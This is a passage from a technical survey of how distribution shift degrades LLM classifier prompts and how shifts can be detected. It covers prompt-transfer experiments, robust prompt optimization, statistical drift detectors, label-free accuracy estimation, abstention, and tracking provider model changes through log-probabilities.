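The shift gap has a simple bound of its own. Let d(S, T) be the total variation distance between the source and target distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of labelled messages. An error rate is an average of zeros and ones, so it cannot change by more than d(S, T) when one distribution replaces the other. The full bound is then

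R_T(p) ≤ R̂(p) + √((L ln T + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)) + d(S, T)

In the earlier example of label shift, where billing's share of the mail rose from 30 to 70 percent, the distance is 0.4, so the error rate can rise by at most 40 points. It rose by six, because the prompt was only 15 points worse on billing messages than on technical ones. With concept shift, the bound can be exact. If outage refunds make up 3 percent of the mail and the company moves all of them to the engineers, the distance is 0.03, and the error rate of a prompt that used to sort them correctly rises by exactly three points.

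The distance is seldom useful for text. Messages typed on a phone rarely match an older message word for word, so d(S, T) could be close to 1 even if the prompt sorts both kinds equally well. Computing it would also require labelled messages from the target distribution, which the company doesn't have yet. The damage depends on whether the prompt fails on the kinds of input that become more common, and testing that requires an experiment.

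### Moving tuned prompts between datasets

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the founding experiment on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*. They took 16 datasets from six tasks and used a prompt optimizer called APE to tune a prompt on each. APE has a language model infer instructions from solved examples and keeps those that score best on further examples. They then tested each prompt on the other datasets for the same task, which gave 30 pairs, and compared its score with that of the prompt tuned on the target dataset. The table shows eight of the pairs. The DROP scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

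| Tuned on | Tested on | Score | Score of the target's own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, number answers | DROP, text answers | 20.1 | 63.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | OpenbookQA (science) | 69.2 | 80.1 |
| Flipkart (product reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | 69.1 | 79.7 |
| Yelp | Flipkart | 78.4 | 85.1 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | HANS (harder version) | 67.2 | 68.4 |
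| MNLI (same task as RTE) | ANLI (harder version) | 45.4 | 46.0 |
| OpenbookQA | SocialIQA (social common sense) | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| DROP, text answers | DROP, number answers | 57.7 | 51.9 |

DROP contains questions about short passages, some with numerical answers and others with answers that are words from the passage. The best prompt tuned on the number questions told the model to answer with a numerical value. Because every tuning example had a numerical answer, asking for "a number" would have scored the same as asking for "a number or a phrase", and adding more number questions could not have shown which instruction was safer.

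The best prompt tuned on text questions called for a single word or phrase. A number fits that description, so the prompt also worked on number questions, and it did better there than the prompt tuned on number questions. The Flipkart prompt had a fault similar to that of the DROP number prompt. It described the task as a choice between positive and negative, although there was a third label, neutral.

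The score fell by more than eight points, Li and colleagues' threshold for a large gap, in only six of the 30 pairs. HANS and ANLI were designed to be harder than RTE and MNLI, yet the borrowed prompts lost only about one point on them. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's own ability to generalize may explain this. The instruction to decide whether one sentence follows from another also still applies when the sentences are trickier. Some results were noisy. The score of the Flipkart prompts on Yelp had a standard deviation of 8.7 points over five tuning runs, and most test sets contained only 150 examples. The DROP gap of 43 points is far larger than this noise.

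To explain the differences, Li and colleagues measured how similar the datasets were in vocabulary and in their mix of labels. Among the four review datasets, the most similar source usually produced the best borrowed prompt. On the commonsense questions, the source with the most similar vocabulary still transferred best, but the source with the most similar mix of labels did not. Those labels are only the letters of the answer options, so their mix has little to do with the content of the task. Neither measure predicted results across tasks, and Li and colleagues leave the question open.

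They attribute the borrowed prompts' wins to the diversity of the examples those prompts were tuned on. OpenbookQA contained 58 percent of all the distinct words in the three commonsense datasets, compared with 51 percent for PIQA and 43 percent for SocialIQA. A prompt tuned on more varied examples is less likely to rely on a feature that they all share. This is plausible, but three datasets are too few to establish it, and in the DROP case the wording of the two prompts already explains the result.

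### Prompt overfitting

A prompt can also fail on new inputs because tuning has filled it with special cases. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an optimizer that rewrites a prompt after each failure tends to add a rule for that failure, so the prompt grows longer and its rules narrower. In the paper's object-counting example, the rule "When the input mentions tomatoes, count them as vegetables, not fruits" may fix one tuning example, whereas a rule to list every item before counting helps with any input.

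They define the scope of a rule as its average relevance, from 0 to 1, over the inputs that the prompt should handle. Their measure of a prompt's inefficiency multiplies its length by the narrowness of its rules:

I(p) = length in tokens × (1 − average scope of the rules)

Suppose the sorter's prompt has 60 tokens and three rules: a general definition of the categories with scope 1, the rule about payments with scope 0.3, and the exception for pages that fail to load with scope 0.02. The average scope is 0.44, so the inefficiency is 60 × 0.56, or about 34. If the developer adds five more exceptions of scope 0.02, using another 100 tokens, the average scope falls to about 0.18. The inefficiency rises to about 132, almost four times its earlier value, although the prompt is less than three times as long.

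The formula is only a guide, since Fu and colleagues never calculate it. They can count tokens, but they rely on a language model to judge whether an edit made the rules narrower. Narrowness also explains only some failures. The tomato rule changes nothing for an input without tomatoes, unless it distracts the model from its other instructions. The sorter's rule about payments did harm because it was too broad. The DROP prompt's rule about numbers was also too broad, because it held for every tuning question but not for every target question.

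Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on two kinds of logic puzzle with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. In one kind, the model works out the order of objects from clues, and in the other it tracks objects through a series of swaps. They also tuned prompts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on two other arithmetic sets. They compared their own optimizer, TextReg, with two earlier ones, TextGrad and REVOLVE, and with a plain prompt asking the model to think step by step. The optimizers started from a 41-token prompt very similar to the plain one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the seven-object puzzles, averaged over four tuning runs.

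| Puzzle and model | Plain prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, Qwen2 7B | 47.4 | 46.6 | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| Ordering, Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4 | 50.4 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Ordering, Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 41.1 | 48.8 | 52.0 |
| Ordering, Phi-3.5 Mini | 50.5 | 46.4 | 38.7 | 55.2 |
| Tracking, Qwen2 7B | 33.9 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 39.1 |
| Tracking, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.5 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 76.6 |
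| Tracking, Llama 3 8B | 36.5 | 38.0 | 41.8 | 48.3 |
| Tracking, Phi-3.5 Mini | 89.1 | 92.8 | 87.7 | 92.2 |

Across six test sets and four models, TextGrad's prompts did worse than the plain prompt in 14 of 24 cases, REVOLVE's in 12 and TextReg's in two. On Phi-3.5 Mini, REVOLVE's prompts did worse on all six test sets. But tuning on small puzzles sometimes helped a lot with larger ones. On the tracking puzzles, both TextGrad and REVOLVE beat the plain prompt in five of eight cases, and on Llama 3.1 TextGrad gained 18 points on puzzles with seven objects.

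TextGrad's prompts also show why an ordinary test set can miss the problem. On three-object puzzles that it had not used for tuning, TextGrad raised accuracy from 91.0 to 92.2 percent for ordering and from 84.5 to 89.8 percent for tracking. But its prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens, and their average accuracy on seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0 to 39.8 percent on the two models for which Fu and colleagues followed the tuning step by step. A developer who tested only on new three-object puzzles would have seen only the improvement. Length alone does not explain the fall, since REVOLVE's final prompts were shorter than TextReg's (131 tokens against 160) but less accurate (43.9 percent against 47.0).

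Changing the model may cause part of the damage. The optimizers tuned every prompt on Qwen2.5 7B, but the table shows results on other models. When Fu and colleagues tuned and tested on the same model for the seven-object tracking puzzles, TextGrad scored 47.6 percent on Llama 3 (up from 38.0), and REVOLVE scored 90.9 percent on Phi-3.5 Mini (up from 87.7). All the optimized prompts in this check beat the plain prompt's scores in the table. The check covers only two models and one type of puzzle, but it suggests that some of the 26 failures by TextGrad and REVOLVE come as much from poor transfer between models as from overfitting to small puzzles.

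The models in the table are also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In a test on the larger Qwen2.5 32B, TextReg scored highest on the seven-object ordering puzzles, with 88.0 percent against 85.8 for TextGrad and 85.3 for REVOLVE. Fu and colleagues don't report a score for the plain prompt in that test, so it doesn't show whether optimized prompts still do worse than a plain one on a larger model.

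### Newer models and hand-written prompts

Evidence from newer models is thinner. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) examined about 20,000 prompt revisions that three optimizers made for five models, including GPT-5.2. They report that revisions that help on one benchmark often fail to help on another. On tasks that require following steps in order, such as joining the last letters of words, adding redundant or irrelevant information was associated with a six-point loss, while telling the model to monitor its own reasoning was associated with a six-point gain.

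Only these two of the 60 associations that Gong and Wen tested remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The optimizers also chose the edits and often made several at once, so the data cannot show that any one edit caused a change. The study supports the idea that good advice for one task can be bad for another, but it provides little evidence about how much a finished prompt's performance drops when the inputs of a single task change.

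All these results on failed transfer concern optimized prompts. Li and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct test of hand-written ones, again on GPT-3.5. They wrote a simple general prompt for each of three tasks and compared it with their optimized prompts. On DROP's text questions, the hand-written prompt scored 37.1, against 20.1 for the prompt tuned on number questions. On Flipkart, the hand-written prompt scored slightly higher than the prompt tuned on Yelp (80.0 against 78.4), but on OpenbookQA it scored lower than the prompt tuned on SocialIQA (60.0 against 71.2).

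This doesn't show that prompts tuned by hand survive a shift better. Nobody had patched the DROP prompt on number questions until they all passed. Whoever wrote it knew that the answer could be a number or a short string, and said so in the prompt. Developers often have such knowledge. The sorter's developer can mention invoices even if no test message contains one, whereas an optimizer that works only from examples has no basis for doing so. But a developer who patches a prompt after each complaint adds special cases much as TextGrad does, and may check each patch on fewer examples than an optimizer would.

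*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compares a hand-written prompt for each of six datasets with versions revised by an optimizer, using GPT-4o mini throughout. The hand-written prompts averaged 74.5 percent and the optimized ones between 74.0 and 74.3 percent. In the hate speech experiment, the hand-written question "Does this input contain hate speech?" had a test error of 14.5 percent, close to the 14.1 percent for the prompt optimized for accuracy. In both studies, each prompt was tested only on the dataset it was made for.

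No study seems to have taken prompts that developers tuned by hand on one set of inputs and scored them with a current model on a shifted set, alongside prompts written for that set. The claim that hand-tuned prompts are brittle under input shift therefore rests on the mechanism, results for optimized prompts, and developers' experience, and nobody has measured the size of the effect on 2026 models.

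### Preparing a prompt for a shift

Developers can try to make a prompt more robust before deploying it, but every method requires some assumption about how the inputs will change.

Li and colleagues' remedy, Generalized Prompt Optimization (GPO), is for developers who have unlabelled inputs from the target distribution. For the review and commonsense tasks, a model first wrote six prompts from different parts of the labelled source data. Each prompt was then used to label the target inputs, and GPO kept an input only if at least five of the six prompts produced the same label. The optimizer then tuned a final prompt on a mixture of source examples and these machine-labelled target examples.

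GPO raised accuracy on OpenbookQA from 71.2 to 78.7 percent, close to the 80.1 percent possible with true labels, and on Flipkart from 78.4 to 80.5 percent. Most of the improvement came from showing the optimizer unlabelled target inputs, which gave 77.5 percent on OpenbookQA and 80.3 percent on Flipkart without the labels. The labels helped more when Li and colleagues let several final prompts vote on each answer. With voting, accuracy on Flipkart was 84.5 percent with the labels and 80.7 percent with only unlabelled inputs.

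GPO did poorly on DROP, where the shift was largest. Only 3.7 percent of the machine-made labels for text questions were correct, even though GPO had kept only labels that at least two of the six prompts produced. All six prompts came from number questions, so they could make the same mistake. The score rose from 20.1 to 27.7, but with a standard deviation of 12 points over five runs, the gain may be due to chance. GPO would also fail under concept shift. After the company moved outage refunds to the engineers, prompts written from old examples would probably all still label those requests "billing". GPO would keep those labels, and the new prompt would follow the old policy.

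Another approach prepares for a range of possible shifts and needs no target inputs. Ordinary tuning picks the prompt with the best average score on the source distribution, while worst-case optimization picks the one with the highest worst-case score across all distributions within a set distance of the source. In the label-shift example, prompt A's accuracy fell from 90.5 to 84.5 percent. Suppose prompt B sorts 89 percent of technical and 88 percent of billing messages correctly, so the same shift lowers its accuracy only from 88.7 to 88.3 percent. The worst-case method picks B if billing's share could rise to 70 percent, but A if it could rise only to 35 percent. The choice depends on how large a shift the developer allows for, and past messages may not reveal how large a shift to expect.

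Yangyang Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, applies this idea to an existing optimizer, InstructZero, and sets the allowed distance to 0.1. In the algorithm, the worst case is a reweighting of the tasks used in tuning, so it does not prepare a prompt for kinds of input that none of those tasks contain. (A related method by Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, looks for the worst case among paraphrases of the prompt and leaves the inputs alone.)

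The reported gains are hard to interpret. Li claims in the abstract an improvement of 25 to 30 points in rewriting text in a formal style and about 25 points in debugging code under shift. But in the full results by task, formal rewriting rises only from 63 to 68 percent and debugging from 50 to 60 percent. Average accuracy over 32 tasks rises from 71.9 to 75.6 percent, with 18 tasks better, eight unchanged and six worse. Li also doesn't explain how the shifted test sets were made, and leaves most of the baseline scores under shift blank in the tables. The smaller figures are safer to use, and they mostly show better average performance rather than robustness to a shift.

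TextReg assumes that general rules will still hold on new inputs and that special cases mostly will not. It adds three controls to a TextGrad-style optimizer. Before each rewrite, a language model sorts the proposed corrections into general rules, patches for particular cases and changes of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also consults a record of how often each rule has come up, since a correction that recurs is more likely to be general. After the rewrite, the program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20 percent, and a model judges whether its rules have become narrower. If either has happened, the instructions for the next rewrite call for a shorter or more general prompt.

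Averaged over the four models, TextReg beat the plain prompt by about 12 points on the larger tracking puzzles and by about two on the larger ordering puzzles. It made almost no difference on the two arithmetic sets. On the original three-object puzzles, it scored about two points below TextGrad, so better accuracy on the target came with slightly lower accuracy on the source.

TextReg also made about twice as many calls to GPT-4o during tuning as TextGrad did, and cost $0.98 per run against $0.63. When Fu and colleagues had TextGrad choose among eight rewrites at each step, which brought its number of calls close to TextReg's, TextReg's average lead on the larger puzzles fell from about seven points to just over two. Much of TextReg's original advantage may therefore come from a more thorough search.

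The puzzles suit TextReg's assumption unusually well, because the rules for tracking three objects also work for seven. But a company's policy can contain narrow but correct exceptions. The rule that engineers handle refunds for outages applies to only a few messages. If it comes up in just one batch of corrections, TextReg's filter could discard it as a patch for a particular case.

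## Noticing a shift without knowing the correct answers

A developer who prepares a prompt for a shift has to guess what the shift will be, while a self-repairing system has to detect the shift once it happens, usually before anyone has labelled the new messages.

Even without the correct labels, a monitor can record features of each message, such as its length or topic, and the sorter's predicted label. If the provider returns probabilities, the monitor can also record the probabilities the model gave to "billing" and "technical". It can then compare these records with those from a period when staff had checked that the sorter worked.

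### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test checks whether two batches could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the new phone app has changed the mail. To use one such test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the developer takes 200 messages from the reference month and 200 from this week, and reduces each message to one number, here its word count. For every possible word count, a program computes the share of messages in each batch with at most that many words. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If nothing had changed, the gap would exceed 13.6 percentage points only about 5 percent of the time. If 25 percent of the old messages and 45 percent of the new ones have at most ten words, the gap is at least 20 points, which is strong evidence of a shift.

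This word-count test would miss a change of topic that left message lengths the same. A common alternative uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning. The distance from a new message's embedding to its nearest neighbours among the old ones measures how unfamiliar the message is. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between narrow and broad measures in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. A narrow measure quickly detects an anticipated shift but may miss others, while a broad one covers more kinds of shift but is less sensitive to each.

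### Watching a stream

If a monitor runs this test every week at a 5 percent error rate, and the weekly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93 percent. A sequential detector accounts for the repeated testing. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) gives the general form, in which the detector updates a statistic after every interaction and raises an alarm the first time the statistic exceeds a threshold b. The threshold is set high enough to keep false alarms rare under normal conditions.

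The classic example is CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954. Let z_t be the score of message t, for example its unfamiliarity, measured in standard deviations above the normal average. The detector starts at W₀ = 0 and computes

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + z_t − k)

With k = 0.5, W falls by an average of half a unit per message in normal operation, so it keeps returning to zero. If the average score rises by one standard deviation, W rises by an average of half a unit per message and passes b = 5 after about ten messages. With these settings and normally distributed scores, false alarms come roughly once every 900 messages. A busy support desk would want a higher threshold, but it would then detect shifts later.

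CUSUM needs a score that somebody chose in advance. Zhou and colleagues let the detector change its score as it learns, by treating detection as a series of bets. Before each message arrives, the detector picks a feature f that it expects to have become more common. The return r_t is the value of f for the new message minus its average over a calibration set of old messages. The detector's wealth M starts at zero and changes by

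M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) · (1 + λ r_t)

where λ limits the size of the bet. Suppose f is 1 for messages of at most ten words and 0 for longer ones, 25 percent of the calibration messages are that short, and λ is 0.5. A short message then multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a long one by 0.875. At the old rate of short messages the average multiplier is exactly 1, and at the new rate of 45 percent it is 1.10, so the wealth grows quickly.

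The formula adds 1 as a fresh stake for each message, which allows for a shift that starts at any point. Without a shift, the stakes are the only source of growth, so average wealth rises by one unit per message. Reaching 1,000 units therefore takes at least 1,000 messages on average, however the detector picks its features, as long as it picks them using only past messages and not the calibration set. With a finite calibration set the guarantee is approximate, but Zhou and colleagues found that a set of 30 messages was enough in their tests. On three real datasets, including one from an AI program that drafts clinical notes, the adaptive detectors found shifts faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate.

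These calculations assume that messages are independent, but real messages are not. A single outage can bring a hundred similar complaints within an hour. Xie makes the same point about language-model systems in general, where users adapt to earlier replies and tool results feed into later prompts. A threshold that works for independent messages may therefore produce too many alarms.

### Counting the predicted labels

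A label-shift test needs only the sorter's answers. Suppose the sorter has 90 percent recall on both categories, which means that it correctly labels 90 percent of billing messages and 90 percent of technical ones. When 30 percent of the mail is truly about billing, the predicted share of billing is

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.34

In a window of 50 messages, we would expect 17 billing predictions and 33 technical ones. After the faulty price update, the monitor counts 33 and 17. The chi-squared statistic squares each difference from the expected count, divides it by that count and adds the results, giving 16²/17 + 16²/33, or about 22.8. Without a shift, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time, so 22.8 makes a shift almost certain. A smaller shift is harder to detect because the counts differ less from the expected ones. If the true share of billing had risen only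 to 40 percent, a typical window would contain 21 billing predictions, and the statistic would be only about 1.4, below 3.84.

The same counts can also give an estimate of the new mix. If b is the true share of billing, the predicted share is 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b), so

b = (predicted share − 0.1) / 0.8

A predicted share of 66 percent gives a true share of 70 percent. The margin of error is about 16 points either way with one window of 50 messages, and under 4 with 1,000 messages. The company can also calculate accuracy without labelling any new messages, by averaging the two recalls weighted by the new shares. Both recalls are 90 percent here, so accuracy has stayed at 90 percent.

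### What unlabelled messages cannot show

Now suppose the mix is back to 30 percent billing and the company decides that engineers will handle half of what used to be billing, for example every request for a refund. Suppose also that the sorter treats refund requests like other billing messages, labelling 90 percent of them "billing". Those answers are now wrong. The sorter is still right about 90 percent of the other 85 percent of the mail, but only about 10 percent of the refund requests, so its accuracy is

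0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78

| Situation | True billing share | Predicted billing share | Estimated true share | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 34% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| After the faulty price update | 70% | 66% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| After the new refund policy | 15% | 34% | 30% | 90% | 78% |

Customers write the same messages as before, and the model gives the same answers with the same probabilities, so the histograms and the estimated accuracy don't change. The monitor raised an alarm about the price update, which didn't reduce accuracy, but it can't detect that the policy more than doubled the error rate.

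A better test could not solve this, because accuracy depends both on how common each message is, which unlabelled data can show, and on P(y | x), the probability of each label for a given message, which they cannot. For any stream of messages and the sorter's answers to them, one possible policy makes every answer correct and another makes every answer wrong. However many messages are collected, the unlabelled data are identical under both policies, so any method must give the same estimate for both, and it will be off by at least 50 percentage points for at least one of them. Statisticians say that accuracy under an arbitrary shift is not identifiable from unlabelled data.

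### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

An estimate therefore needs an assumption about what has stayed the same. The correction for predicted labels assumed label shift, under which billing messages still read as they used to and the old recalls still apply. The correction also requires the sorter to predict "billing" at different rates for the two categories. If the rates were equal, the predicted share would be the same for every mix.

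Under input shift, P(y | x) stays fixed, so the company can estimate accuracy on the new messages by reweighting its old labelled ones to resemble them. Suppose the sorter gets 94 percent of long messages and 78 percent of short ones right, and the share of short messages rises from 25 to 45 percent. Each old short message then counts 1.8 times and each long one about 0.73 times, and the estimated accuracy falls from 90 to 86.8 percent. Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of message in the new mail appeared in the old mail too, because it can't make up for a kind of message that the company has never labelled.

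The reweighting gives a wrong estimate if the old and new short messages differ in a way the monitor does not record. The old ones may have come from experienced customers who wrote "invoice", and the new ones from phone users who write "u took my money twice". If the sorter gets only 60 percent of the new short messages right, its true accuracy is 78.7 percent, about eight points below the estimate.

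Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) studied this error in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. The missing variable may lie outside the text, such as who wrote it, or may be in the text but absent from the numerical representation that the estimator uses. They tested GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems it had probably seen in training, and on altered versions of the problems. They estimated its performance on the altered problems from the originals, combining reweighting with a model that predicts the loss on each problem. The estimates were too optimistic even when only surface details such as numbers had changed, and more so when the problem needed different reasoning.

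Lin and colleagues also derive a worst-case estimate:

worst-case loss = estimated loss + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The data determine σ, the typical error of the loss predictor, and ν, which grows as the weights become more uneven. The other three factors describe the omitted variables. C_Y measures how much they would improve the loss predictor, C_D how much they would change the weights, and ρ how closely these two effects go together. The user can't compute these three factors without the missing variables and has to guess them, perhaps by dropping some known features and measuring the effect. In the mathematics test, Lin and colleagues raised the product of the three until the bound met the true performance. They needed the correct answers to do this, so the test shows that a suitable value exists but not that someone without those answers would have chosen it. The bound also assumes that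 P(y | x) stays fixed once all the missing variables are known, so it would not cover the new refund policy unless the policy counted as one of those variables.

### Detection and abstention in SHIFT-JEV

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried several of these tests on language models that choose from a fixed list of options, as the sorter does. They used versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters that return a probability for every option. For each decision, their system, SHIFT-JEV, records how evenly the model spreads probability across the options, the gap between the top two, and the total probability given to permitted answers. It also measures how far the input's embedding lies from those of familiar inputs. With the smaller model, it checks whether the answer changes when the options are reordered.

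To test the detectors, Saeed and colleagues built streams of 200 familiar inputs followed by 200 that were partly or wholly shifted. The table shows the percentage of wholly shifted streams in which each detector raised an alarm, for the smaller and then the larger model. The risk score combines several of the signals into one prediction of error. The last column gives the false alarm rate on streams without a shift, where the target was 5 percent.

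| Detector | New subject matter | Inputs that fit no listed category | Changed mix of labels | Altered option list | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on the highest probability | 98 / 97 | 98 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 34 / 8 | 2 / 5 |
| CUSUM on embedding distance | 97 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 5 |
| CUSUM on the risk score | 99 / 97 | 100 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 36 / 20 | 7 / 3 |
| Chi-squared test on predicted labels | 97 / 94 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 99 | 70 / 64 | 6 / 10 |

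Only the detector that counts predicted labels caught a changed mix of labels, after about 36 messages on average. Each message still looked familiar and the models' confidence didn't change, so the other detectors had no change to measure. When only half of the later inputs came from the changed mix, the detection rate fell to 80 and 86 percent. The mixes were also extreme, with category ratios of 10 or 100 to one, so these rates are weak evidence of how well milder shifts would be detected. Saeed and colleagues didn't test a change of policy, and by the argument above none of these detectors could have found one.

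An alarm is more useful if the system can respond by acting more cautiously. SHIFT-JEV abstains when a decision's risk score is above a threshold, which for the sorter would mean passing the message to a person. To set the threshold, the program splits labelled calibration data in half. It uses one half to fit the risk score and propose thresholds, then tests the thresholds on the other half, from strictest to most permissive. A threshold passes if the upper limit on the error rate among answered inputs, calculated at 90 percent confidence, is below a target such as 10 percent. If 12 of 200 answered messages are wrong, the limit is about 9 percent and the threshold passes, but if 16 are wrong, the limit is about 11 percent and it fails. The program stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

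This certifies the error rate only for inputs from the same distribution as the calibration data. For unseen shifts, Saeed and colleagues could only count how often the error rate exceeded the target in 27 tests per model, covering nine shifts and three training runs. With a 10 percent target, SHIFT-JEV exceeded it in four tests on the smaller model, answering 33 percent of the inputs, and in six tests on the larger one, answering 60 percent. A threshold on the highest option probability alone, certified on a larger pool of data, exceeded the target in 15 tests on the smaller model and five on the larger one. So the extra signals probably help the smaller model, but there is no sign that they help the larger one. With a 5 percent target, SHIFT-JEV never exceeded it, but only because it answered almost none of the inputs.

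The failures depended on the kind of shift. On bank customers' questions with 77 possible categories, the closest test to a real support desk, the system abstained on every question after the shift, which is safe but leaves all the work to people. On exam questions, where the models were often confidently wrong, switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm still left the error rate above 10 percent in 44 percent of streams for the smaller model and 84 percent for the larger. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, SHIFT-JEV still answered about 60 percent of the questions, all wrongly. The sorter could make the same mistake with a message about neither billing nor a technical fault.

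### Alarms for harmful shifts only

A detector that reacts to every change will interrupt the support desk for harmless ones. Two methods aim to raise an alarm only when performance has fallen.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that relies on disagreement between plausible versions of a classifier. The classifier's last layer produces a distribution over possible outputs instead of a single output. For a batch of old inputs, the program draws many sets of predictions from this distribution and finds the set that disagrees most often with the classifier's usual answers. Repeating this on many old batches shows how much disagreement is normal. A new batch triggers an alarm if its maximum disagreement is above a threshold such as the 90th percentile of the old values. The method assumes that plausible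 versions can disagree more on inputs the classifier has not learned to handle.

With batches of 50 inputs, D3M detected 69 percent of harmful shifts in heart-disease records, 74 percent in everyday photographs and 99 percent in microscope images of tissue. The heart-disease figure was unstable, with a standard deviation of 33 points across runs. On hospital records from successive half-years, where accuracy barely changed, D3M raised few alarms. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test language models, and a company that rents a model cannot replace the model's last layer. The company could instead run several prompts and watch for disagreement, but prompts can share a mistake, as they did in Li and colleagues' DROP experiment. Disagreement also won't reveal a policy change, because the inputs and predictions stay the same.

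Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid this limit by using a few true labels. A second model labels a large number of inputs cheaply, and a small labelled sample corrects its bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = error rate by machine labels + (error rate by true labels − error rate by machine labels, both on the labelled sample)

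Suppose an LLM judge applies the old refund policy perfectly and finds that the sorter gets 10 percent of messages wrong. On a random sample that staff have also labelled, the judge again finds 10 percent wrong, but the staff find 22 percent. The correction adds the 12-point difference, which gives the right estimate of 22 percent. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

The monitor then computes a lower confidence limit for the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds an upper limit for the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. If the labelled inputs are a random sample, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, regardless of the shift or the quality of the machine labels.

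Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 2-billion-parameter model answering questions, with one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using true labels alone. The alarm came earlier with better machine labels, at step 509 on average with a 3-billion-parameter labeller and step 450 with GPT-4.1. In a separate test on images, a method with no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

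Much of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment. If the sorter's error rate rose from 10 to 22 percent after 1,000 messages, the average would take another 714 messages to rise by five points, even if every label were known. Averaging this way suits a slow decline better than a policy that changes overnight. A company that expects sudden changes could restart the average regularly, although each restart discards evidence and adds another chance of a false alarm.

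### Detecting a changed model

A change of model is easier to isolate because the monitor can choose the input. It sends the same prompt again and again, so any lasting change in the output must come from the provider's side. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because a provider processes different users' requests together and on different machines. The method therefore compares averages:

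1. Collect N replies from each of two periods.
2. List every token that appears in any reply. If a token is missing from a reply, assign it the lowest log-probability in that reply.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each period, and let S be the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Pool the 2N replies, split them at random into two groups of N, and recompute S. Repeat this many times.
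5. The p-value is the share of random splits whose S is at least as large as the original. A small value is evidence of a change.

Chauvin and colleagues compared this with two other methods on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each model by fine-tuning it, adding noise to its weights or removing some of the weights. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a method assigns a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The costs are for sampling one endpoint (one model at one provider) every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

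| Method | Area under the curve | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The method detects changes modestly better overall than the algebra questions, though the difference is within the margin of error. It costs over 2,000 times less, which makes it practical to watch many endpoints at once. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared the S value for adjacent 24-hour windows with its recent history, instead of using the permutation test, and flagged only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose published weights might lead customers to expect stability. They found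 none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

No provider confirmed any of these suspected changes. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the flagged changes was probably a superficial change to how the provider converts tokens to text. The method also works only where the provider returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23 percent of the reachable endpoints returned them.

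An alarm shows that something on the provider's side has changed, but not whether the sorter now does worse. If the messages and the policy have stayed the same, the company's old labelled messages are still valid, so it can measure any damage directly by running the prompt on them again, without new labels. A cheap test every hour and a regression test after each alarm would cover most model changes, except those that leave the first token of the reply unaffected.

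### Monitoring in practice

Few of these methods have been tested much in live systems. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 evaluated it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from industry sources and vendors' claims. Naveed and colleagues also found that tools largely automate collecting data and raising alarms, but people still do much of the work of configuring monitors, investigating alarms and responding to them.

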